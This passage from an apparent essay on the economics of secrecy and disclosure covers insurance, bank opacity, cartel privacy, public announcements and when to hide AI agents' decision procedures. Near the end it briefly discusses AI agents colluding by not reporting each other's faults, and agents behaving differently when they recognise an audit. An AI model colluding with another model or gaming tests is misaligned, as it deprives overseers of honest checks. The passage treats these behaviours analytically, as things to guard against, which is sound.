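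The news can even help if the farmers can act on it. Suppose it lets them put all their seed in the right field and harvest 200 sacks. Farmers with a contract get 100 sacks each, for a utility of 10. Without a contract, each expects half of √200, which is again 7.07, so the harvest has to double just to make up for the lost insurance.

A farmer who secretly learns the outcome can sign if he is going to be unlucky and refuse otherwise, which raises his expected utility to 8.54 and lowers his neighbour's to 3.54. But if the neighbour suspects this, he will take any willingness to sign as evidence that the farmer's barn will be empty. The neighbour will then refuse, and both will return to an expected utility of 5.

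People may still work hard to obtain such information. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone has the same prospects, so there is nothing to insure and public news leaves expected utility at 9.54. Someone who learned the news alone could raise their expected utility to 10.21 by trading on it, or to 10.88 by speculating and then publishing it.

Reading a program can reveal the same information as a forecast. Suppose two delivery companies are considering an agreement to lend each other trucks, and each plans its routes with a program that contains its order book. If either company can read the other's program before they sign, it may learn which of them will be short of trucks. The company that expects to have trucks to spare will then refuse to sign.

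Unlike the programs in the earlier games, this one reveals a fact about the world rather than a way of choosing. Randomising protects a player in matching pennies but doesn't help here, because the program's choices don't affect who runs short. Each company could safely publish the rule "lend every idle truck", since its partner would learn from it that the company will keep its promise, but not who will need help. The deal can also fail without anyone behaving badly, whereas the venture in the password game failed because the reader would have stolen the money.

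### Why a bank might hide its loans

Suppose Emma has $100 and will badly need $70 of it next month. A company needs $50 now for a project that will pay $100 in two months with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing. If Emma lends it the $50 directly, she will have to raise another $20 next month by selling part of her claim. Liam will have $100 by then and could buy it. But he is an expert, and if he can read the company's file, he will know whether the project will fail. If so, he will pay nothing for the claim, and Emma will be $20 short.

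Dang, Gorton and colleagues argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017) that banks exist partly to solve this problem. In their model, Emma deposits her $100 with a bank, which lends $50 to the company and keeps the file secret. Next month Liam deposits his $100, and the bank pays Emma her $70 whether the project is going well or badly. When the project ends, Liam gets about $102 if it succeeded and $80 if it failed, which averages $100. Emma gets another $33 if it succeeded. Both savers break even on average, and the company gets a cheaper loan because it doesn't have to compensate Emma for the risk of being short of money.

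The arrangement works only if Liam doesn't investigate. He would save $20 by staying away from a failing project, and the chance of failure is 10%, so the information is worth $2 to him. He has no reason to investigate if finding out would cost him at least that much. If it would cost only $1, the bank has to promise Emma $60 instead of $70, or lend the company $40 instead of $50. Banks therefore do best with safe loans that outsiders find hard to judge. Companies with risky or easily understood projects may do better to raise money from investors who can see everything.

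Dang and colleagues assume that the bank can't interpret the secret details either. In their example, a bank lends for office buildings, and a hedge fund that knew which firms managed the buildings could tell the good loans from the bad. The bank couldn't do so even with that information, so it has no bad news to conceal.

The main argument against opacity is that a real bank often does know about its losses. The same secrecy that protects Emma would let a bank keep taking deposits after making loans that were never worth making. Dang and colleagues leave both bankers' misconduct and bank runs out of their model. Regulators have tended to favor more disclosure. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, made disclosure one of three pillars of its proposed new rules so that investors could discipline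 banks.

Secrecy can also fail suddenly. Suppose investigating costs Liam $3, so he doesn't bother. If a rumour then raises his estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 30%, the information becomes worth $6 and he will investigate, even if the bank raises his return on success enough to make up for the extra risk. If he can't investigate, he may keep his money, and he may avoid sound banks too because he can't tell them from bad ones. In either case, Emma may not get her $70.

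A third party can inspect the books instead. Government examiners inspect banks and keep their findings secret, so in principle they can stop reckless lending without telling Liam about every loan that is about to fail. But research that Dang and colleagues cite finds that unfavourable examination results eventually show up in share prices. Outsiders also have a stake in how well the examiners do their job, because if the government insures deposits, the insurer pays for losses that the bank managed to hide.

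### Cartels that keep their members in the dark

In insurance, shared ignorance helps the people who sign and needn't harm anyone else. In a cartel, the customers pay for it.

A weather forecast can spoil collusion. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) describe two sellers who each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If they see a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and split a reduced profit, much as the players in the earlier card-guessing game earned less once both had seen the card. The example introduces a less obvious problem, in which the harmful information is about the sellers themselves.

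Several cartels deliberately kept their members from seeing each other's individual figures. In the isostatic graphite cartel, the members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that they saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary, which reported back only aggregate statistics. Economists, following George Stigler's work in 1964, have usually assumed that cartel members want to see each other's prices and sales so that they can catch cheats. The cartels are unlikely to have hidden the figures to comply with the law, since they were plainly breaking it already.

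Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that a firm with better information about its rivals can cheat more profitably. They consider cartels in which each firm agrees to sell only in its home market. One of their examples has ten firms with one home market each. At a price p, customers in each market buy s − p units, where s is 3 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. Demand stays the same from one period to the next with a probability that we set at 0.9. A firm can supply its home market at no cost and the other markets at a cost of 1 per unit. In its home market, it charges 1.95 if demand was high in the last period and 1.55 if it was low.

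A cheating firm slightly undercuts the others in their home markets. If it doesn't know where demand is high, it does best by charging just under 1.55, which wins every market but is lower than necessary in half of them. If it has seen every firm's sales, it can charge just under 1.95 where demand was high.

| What the members see | Average gain from cheating in an unfamiliar market | Total gain from cheating everywhere | Weight on the next period needed to deter cheating |
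|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales only | 1.07 | 10.4 | 79% |
| Every firm's prices and sales | 1.35 | 12.7 | 82% |

The totals include one market whose demand the cheat can always work out, because it is high exactly when demand in the cheat's own market is low. The last column shows the minimum weight each firm must give the next period's profit, relative to this period's, for the threat of a permanent price war to deter cheating. If the firms' weight is 80%, the cartel survives only with privacy.

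Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under certain conditions, more information can never make such a cartel easier to sustain. The most important condition is that each firm can always tell when a rival has sold in its home market, so it doesn't need sales figures to catch a cheat. A firm must also be able to set the best home price without knowing about demand elsewhere. For their main theorem, they also assume that the firms know each other's costs, which lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible. If sales in a rival's territory are hard to detect, an intermediate amount of information can be best for the cartel, because its members need some information to catch cheats. The evidence from real cartels fits this theory, but Sugaya and Wolitzky call their statistical evidence weak and don't rule out other explanations.

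Privacy can matter even if costs and demand never change. In another of their examples, one firm alternates between a high price, which earns it more, and a low price, which keeps its rival out. An intermediary tells the firm when to do which, but doesn't tell the rival. The rival expects a high price only half the time, which isn't enough to tempt it in. If it could see the firm's past prices, it would know when the next high price was due and would enter then. Here the secret is part of a decision procedure and not a fact about the world. (The proof covers only a tiny range of cases, in which the firms give the next period between 14.8% and 14.9% of the weight of the current one.)

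*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) describes a real bidding ring that took a similar precaution. Whenever the ring was worried about cheating, it kept the winning bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. A contractor who knows that the lowest bid will be $97,000 can steal the job by bidding $96,900, but without that information he has to bid much lower or risk cheating and losing anyway.

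These results complicate the work of antitrust authorities. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, write that authorities object when firms exchange individual costs, prices or sales, but that exchanging totals is legal. One cartel they discuss had switched from individual figures to totals. (In Japan, the authorities refused to allow even totals in the titanium sponge industry, because it had only two firms and each could subtract its own sales to find the other's.) According to MIT News, firms accused of price-fixing sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have colluded, and the theory weakens that defence.

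Competing firms can now rely on a shared pricing algorithm to keep information secret. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software collects data from competing landlords and recommends rents to them. With such cases in mind, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, ask what an algorithm with data on current demand should disclose to its clients to maximise their joint profit.

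Suppose two sellers have no costs, and at price p customers buy 8 − p units in slow periods and 12 − p in busy ones, with each kind of period equally likely. Each seller values the next period's profit at 52% of the current period's. A monopolist would charge 4 in slow periods and 6 in busy ones. But a seller gains most from undercutting when there are many customers to win, so if the algorithm reveals demand, the two sellers can't sustain a price above about 1.87 in busy periods.

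| What the algorithm reveals | Price in slow periods | Price in busy periods | Sellers' average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 4 | 1.87 | 17.5 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Hiding demand raises the price in both kinds of period, and in slow ones raises it above what a monopolist would charge. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's basic model, the sellers do best if the algorithm reveals the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. Customers then pay more at every level of demand than they would if the algorithm revealed everything. The sellers can know the algorithm's disclosure rule without harming the cartel, but seeing the demand data as well would harm it. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider the limited evidence on RealPage consistent with this model, but acknowledge that a company like RealPage may have aims other than maximising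 its clients' joint profit.

### When everyone leans on the same announcement

Information can also do harm when there is no agreement to break. Morris and Shin study a large group of people who each want to choose a number close to both an unknown true value and the numbers others choose. Investors are in this position if they care both about what a share is worth and about what others will pay for it. Each person has a private estimate and hears the same public announcement as everyone else, and both contain random errors.

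The announcement is the better guide to what other people will do, because they have all heard it too. So people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. Write x for a person's private estimate and y for the announcement, and let β and α be their precisions (a source is more precise if its errors are smaller). If r is the weight people put on matching each other, then each person chooses

(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

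Someone who cared only about the truth would use the same formula with r = 0. Any error in the announcement shifts everyone's choice in the same direction, while people leave much of their private knowledge unused. Matching others is zero-sum in this model, since whoever is closer to the crowd gains at the expense of those further away, so the group as a whole benefits only from being close to the truth.

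With r = 3/4 and private estimates whose average squared error is 1, the results are:

| Precision of the announcement, relative to a private estimate | Weight people give it | Weight its accuracy justifies | Average squared error of their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One-eighth | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| One-half | 67% | 33% | 1 |
| Equal | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

A poor announcement leaves people further from the truth than no announcement. Even the announcement in the second row would help if people gave it only the weight its accuracy justified, and the average squared error would fall to 0.89. Morris and Shin connect this to official statistics. Australia, for example, switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because errors in the monthly figures were making markets too volatile.

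A widely read program could have the same effect. If many traders can read one bank's pricing model, and each wants to quote a price that the others will accept, they will follow the model more closely than its accuracy justifies. This doesn't necessarily hurt the bank.

Commentators took the result as a warning against openness at central banks. In a comment on the original article, Svensson (2006) argued that the model favours openness. Making an announcement more precise does harm only if its precision relative to a private estimate is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This threshold is at most one-eighth, at r = 3/4, and is positive only if people care more about matching each other than about the truth. Central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster, so Svensson finds it very unlikely that their information is so much worse. In this model, an announcement at least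 as precise as a private estimate is always better than no announcement.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply but pointed out that the errors may not be independent. Suppose a mistaken conventional wisdom has influenced both everyone's private estimates and one of the central bank's two sources. In one version of their example, the bank's best estimate from both sources is twice as precise as an estimate from the untainted source alone. Yet people's average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it ignores the tainted source, because the best estimate repeats a mistake that people are already making. If the conventional wisdom affects the tainted source only half as strongly, publishing the best estimate lowers the error to 0.2. Which version is more realistic is an empirical question.

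The answer also depends on whether the central bank can act on its information as well as announce it. James and Lawler (2007) extend the model to allow this and find that the bank should then never disclose the information.

Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, identify when information helps or harms the players as a group in a broad class of games that includes this one. Small changes to a game can reverse the effect. When two firms selling the same product each decide how much to produce, better information always raises their expected joint profit. With three firms, better public information can lower it, and with four or more, better private information can too. In a game where people contribute to a public good, more information always helps if they are unsure how much their contributions will produce, and always hurts if they are unsure what contributing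 will cost.

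## When a designer should keep an agent's procedure private

Small changes to a game can decide whether information helps or hurts, so no single policy on openness suits every agent. In each of the ten games below, someone loses when one party can read another's decision procedure or learn what it knows. The last column lists measures that would help even if the agent's code were public.

| Game | What the reader learns | Who reads | Who loses | What helps without secret code |
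|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The draw | The opponent | The agent | Random bits generated after the reading |
| Airport patrols | Today's guard posts | The attacker | The defender | A public policy with a fresh draw each day |
| Chicken | That the program gives way | The other driver | The program's owner | A binding rule to refuse some of the time |
| Commitment game | The other player's action | The player who responds | The reader | A believable promise to read less than half the time |
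| Password game | The password | The business partner | Both | A password generated after the reading |
| Go | Mistakes in a fixed policy | A program trained to attack it | The Go program | Retraining and deeper search, but only in part |
| Two-period sale | What the buyer would pay | The seller | The buyer | A binding limit on the price he accepts |
| Haggling | The reservation price | The other trader | The agent's owner | A believable promise to pay no more than a set price |
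| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | That a player is selfish | The partner | Both | A binding tit-for-tat program |
| Insurance | Who will suffer the loss | Either party | Both | A contract signed before the news |

Six of these remedies are binding promises or contracts, three are random choices made after others have read the procedure, and Go has no full remedy. Secrecy is therefore often a substitute for the ability to commit. An owner who can bind an agent to a rule has less to hide than one who can swap the code at any moment, because readers have no reason to believe a promise written in code that can be swapped. Binding rules also have drawbacks, since a buyer who can't go above a set price will lose some good deals.

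### Questions for a designer

Five questions cover most of what separates these games.

1. Are the two sides' interests directly opposed? If so, being readable can't help the agent. It does no harm either if the policy is optimal and the draw is private. If nobody knows the optimal policy, as in Go, the owner should keep the weights private and still expect attackers to find some of the flaws.
2. Does the other side have to trust the agent before it will deal? Then the owner should show the part of the procedure that decides whether the agent keeps its side of the bargain, and store passwords and price limits somewhere else.
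3. Would a reader see that the agent gives way under pressure? Secrecy is a poor defence here, since an opponent can find out by pushing. The owner should change the rule first and then publish it.
4. Does the agent have random bits that a reader can't reproduce? It needs them wherever the best policy is mixed. In a simple trust game they work against the owner, because a reader who sees only the policy knows the agent can still cheat now and then.
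5. Will the same parties meet again? If so, what the agent accepts today tells the other side what to ask for tomorrow, so its valuation needs more protection. Repetition also makes it more useful to publish a conditional rule such as tit for tat, because the other side has time to respond to it.

A designer should often publish some parts of an agent's procedure and keep others private. Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys a part every month from the same supplier. The part costs the supplier $30 to make, and the company would pay up to $50. The supplier has to trust the agent to pay its bills, so the company should publish the payment rule. But if the agent raises its offer each time the supplier refuses, the company should keep that rule private, because a supplier who knows it will keep refusing until the offer reaches $50.

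Hiding the $50 limit would help for a while. A better fix is to have the agent accept any price up to $40, accept a higher price p with probability slightly below 10/(p − 30), and never pay more than $50. If the part costs $30 to make, the supplier gains $10 by asking for $40. At $50, the agent accepts slightly less than half the time, so the supplier's expected gain is just under $10. The company can publish the whole rule, including the limit, because the supplier no longer profits from knowing it. But the company needs a good estimate of the supplier's costs. If the part costs $35 to make, the supplier gains $5 by asking for $40 and expects nearly $7.50 from asking for $50.

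### Why there is no general test

A designer can't rely on a short list of questions to decide every game. Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that determining whether disclosure helps is co-NP-hard when the reader sees the draw. In a 2024 sequel, they proved that it is NP-hard when the reader sees only the policy, whether the goal is to benefit both players, raise their total payoff or benefit one particular player. Every known method for problems this hard can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

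These results cover the worst case, and most small games are much easier to solve if reading lowers the reader's payoff only slightly. When the reader sees the draw and no two payoffs are equal, the time to find every equilibrium is proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. The 2023 paper also shows that such equilibria follow the pattern of the trust game between Alice and Bobble, where the readable player occasionally deviates from its usual action and the reader checks some of the time. A designer can therefore find them by hand in a small game.

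For each deviation, the designer divides the readable player's gain if nobody reads it by its loss if somebody does. The tempting deviation is the one with the highest ratio. Bobble gains 125 by stealing unnoticed and loses 25 if Alice checks, a ratio of 5. Suppose it could also overcharge her, gaining 50 if unnoticed and losing 25 if she checks, a ratio of 2. To deter a deviation with ratio r, Alice has to check with probability at least r/(r + 1), which is 5/6 for theft and 2/3 for overcharging. Checking often enough to deter theft therefore deters overcharging too, so the designer needs to consider only the deviation with the highest ratio.

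The shortcut has limits. Games that unfold in several steps often have ties when written as a single table. Bobble's game has one, since both sides get 0 if Alice walks out, whatever the AI would have done, but it is small enough to solve anyway. The designer also has to know what would happen without reading, and finding the equilibria of a large game can be slow even if it has no ties. In practice, misjudging the other side's payoffs is probably a bigger danger than running out of computing time.

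### The case for openness

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that thousands of people use the system, some change sides, and the enemy can steal the equipment. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), it remains one of the main design principles in cryptography.

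Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers may keep a procedure private, but its security should depend only on a secret that is small and easy to replace. The draw in matching pennies is ideal, because a player whose draw leaks loses only that round and makes a new draw for the next. An owner's budget is less suitable, since it may stay the same from one purchase to the next. A neural network's weights are the least suitable, because they are expensive to replace and retrained versions of the Go program KataGo still had flaws that attackers could find.

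Banks, employers and other institutions that score people often keep the scoring rule secret because they fear gaming, in which applicants change whatever the rule measures without becoming better borrowers or workers. Applicants still try to game a secret rule by guessing what it measures, and their guesses can make the rule less accurate.

Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and the others don't, and anyone can add up to 40 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards. A bank that knows this approves only scores of 640 or more. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who starts between 600 and 639 raises their score to 640 and nobody who starts lower can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

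Suppose the bank hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 638. Those who start below 638 and can reach it stop there, and the bank turns down every good applicant who started below 640. If applicants believe the cutoff is 642, the error is also two points, but the harm is much smaller because only those who started at 600 or 601 give up.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as a bank's error rate when loan applicants respond to their own estimate of its rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. The paper measures this difference using about 20,000 loan records from the lending website Prosper and a simulation in which applicants inferred the rule from other people's results. The difference was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still about 4 points when each had seen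 4,096.

Much of the harm from secrecy fell on creditworthy applicants. When information was scarce, the hidden rule rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants whom the published rule would have approved. One simulated applicant already qualified for a loan, but because the bank had refused most of her contacts, she altered her record and lost the loan. Secrecy was hardest on people with few contacts on the site because they had less to learn from.

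The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes correct the bank's own errors. The bank in this model also makes the avoidable mistake of using a rule designed for informed applicants while keeping them uninformed. If it could predict their guesses, it could adjust the rule to fit, but hiding the rule makes applicants harder to understand, so the bank usually can't predict them.

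Hiding a rule does a designer more harm if the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a college that is still learning whom to admit, and applicants who know only the rules from earlier years. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the college's mistakes. One possible multiplier is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old rules, so γ = 0.9 gives ten times as many mistakes. A college that already had a perfect rule and never changed it would avoid the problem, because applicants who knew the old rules would also know the current one.

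Publishing an algorithm can even improve what applicants do. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer that screens job applicants, and finds that the employer gains by publishing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions. Under some of them, the algorithm's predictions become more accurate, even though applicants can game it with little effort. The applicants may end up worse off. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers worked, notes that the study leaves out other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition.

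### When secrecy is worth its cost

Gaming is a problem when applicants can easily change what a rule measures without becoming better applicants. A lender can safely tell people that it rewards repaying debts on time, but if it has noticed that good customers tend to fill in forms in the morning, it can't reveal that it uses this pattern, because everyone would start filling them in then. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, list two harms of gaming, the effort people waste on it and the worse decisions or extra screening that follow.

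A separate concern is that a competitor who gets an agent's weights can use them without paying for the training. Owners who expect this may invest less in training. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of research on pricing software, describes full transparency between firms as unrealistic, partly because a firm with a superior pricing algorithm wants to keep it private. A competitor with a copy of an agent can also rehearse against it before a negotiation or an auction. In zero-sum games, the risk of such rehearsal is the best reason for secrecy when the owner can't be sure that the policy is optimal.

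Cofone and Strandburg point out that companies can also use claims about gaming and trade secrets to avoid scrutiny of their own bias, carelessness or cost-cutting. Amazon once developed a CV-screening program that systematically disadvantaged women. The public has an interest in knowing about such a flaw, whether or not the rest of the code is valuable. They therefore argue that the decision about what to disclose shouldn't be left to the company.

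### Showing part of the procedure

Owners rarely have to choose between revealing all of an agent's procedure and revealing none of it. They can publish the policy and hide the result of each random draw, as the airport defenders do. They can also disclose a secret only if the other side has bound itself not to misuse it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. Suppose country A offers country B a share of a territory whose total value is 100, and they fight for all of it if B refuses. War costs each side 10. B wins 80% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong B expects 70 from fighting and a weak B expects 20. A thinks B has a 20% chance of being strong. A does best to offer 20, which gives it 66 on average, while an offer of 70 would give it 30. If B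 is strong, it refuses the offer of 20 and they go to war, which gives A 10 and B 70 on average.

B could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find the weak point in its defences. A would then attack that point, and B would lose, say, 15. Since A would offer a strong opponent barely more than 70, B would gain almost nothing from the inspection to offset that loss. B therefore refuses, and the war goes ahead even though B could have prevented it by proving its strength.

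Now suppose each country acts through a binding program that can read the other's. B's program admits the inspectors only if A's program is certain to give a strong B 80 without exploiting the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing. B gets 80 instead of 70, A gets 20 instead of 10, and both avoid the losses of a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as the others could limit it to without revealing their secrets to it.

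B's program should decide whether to reveal its secret based on what A's program will do with it. A program that revealed its secrets to everyone would leave its owner open to attack. Demanding an equal secret in return wouldn't help B, because knowing A's weak point doesn't protect B's. The method also works only if A's program stays in force after the inspection, because B can't make A forget what it has learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe these abilities as beyond current systems and treat their result as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate.

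### When the cooperation is collusion

A designer who controls several agents can also decide how much they learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues describe this choice with a transparency map, which specifies what each program will believe about its opponent, depending on which program the opponent is. Maps range from those that produce the same belief about every opponent, which reveals nothing, to those that identify the opponent exactly.

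They tested maps between these extremes on eight simple programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. Each program had a caution level, the probability it had to assign to suitable opponents before it would cooperate. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In simulations where the more successful programs spread, all populations with transparency of at least 0.48 ended up cooperating fully, and no others did.

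Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the map reflected how the programs behaved, and 0.07 when it reflected how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Some of these results rest on an unproved assumption about how long certain mathematical proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

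Sometimes a designer doesn't want agents to cooperate. Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work. Each agent does better by reporting the other's faults, but both prefer that neither reports than that both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet, and the company wants the agents to defect. It should therefore limit what they know about each other, perhaps even whether they run on the same model. If real agents have sharp thresholds too, a small reduction in what they know could either have no effect or end the collusion. The experiments used only short handwritten programs, so nobody knows where the threshold lies for language models.

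Customers have the same reason to worry about sellers who can read each other's pricing software. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers who each use an algorithm to set a price in response to the other's, and who revise their algorithms from time to time. Even if the code is secret, a seller can learn its rival's algorithm by trying each possible price and watching the response. With 50 possible prices, this takes at most 50 quick trials.

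In the simplest version, there are only two prices, high and low. If the rival always charges the low price, a seller does best to install an algorithm that copies the rival's price. Prices stay low at first. But when the rival next revises its algorithm, it sees that the seller will match a high price, so it raises its price and installs a copying algorithm too. For two common types of demand, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome, and the sellers can reach it without communicating.

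Hiding the sellers' strategies more thoroughly might not lower prices either. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models firms that never learn each other's strategies and assume they can't influence their rival's prices. Prices can still reach collusive levels.

### Rivals, auditors and the public

The losses in the table arise because the reader is also a player and uses what it learns. An auditor outside the game who keeps the findings from the players can read a procedure without causing these losses. The auditor can also create the trust that some deals need. In the password game, an auditor could certify that one partner's program is written to cooperate, without showing the password to the other. Such audits depend on the auditor's honesty and security, and on the agent not behaving differently when it recognises a test. Confidential audits can also leak, as when bank examiners'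 unfavourable findings eventually showed up in share prices.

Cofone and Strandburg recommend different disclosures for three groups: the people an algorithm makes decisions about, its owner's competitors, and the general public. They would start with error rates, including whether the algorithm wrongly refuses people more often than it wrongly approves them, and whether this differs between social groups. These figures don't help applicants game the algorithm or competitors copy it. A large imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut. They argue that even when the company's concerns about gaming or copying are genuine, regulators can usually require it to reveal the main features of the algorithm's training data and design.

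AI developers already disclose different parts of their agents' procedures, and rivals learn different things from each:

| What the owner makes available | What a rival can learn | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | How often the agent is wrong, and about whom | Almost the whole procedure |
| Published rules of behaviour | How the agent is supposed to respond | The weights, and how far the agent follows the rules |
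| Use of the running agent | An estimate of its policy that improves with testing | The weights and the owner's instructions |
| The weights | Its exact probabilities for any prompt the rival tries | The draw and the owner's instructions |

Open weights reveal the most to a rival and provide a copy to rehearse against, but someone who downloads the model behind a shopping agent still doesn't know the owner's budget. The developer can't withdraw weights once others have copied them, so it should check the model for exploitable habits before release. Every owner who uses the model inherits those habits, and may have had no say in the release.

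Published rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec reveal much less to a rival, but they also give others less reason to trust the agent, since models don't always comply and an owner's instructions can override some of the rules. An auditor with access to both the weights and the instructions could check whether a particular agent is bound by the rules its owner advertises, and tell the agent's trading partners the result without giving them a copy of the model to practise on.
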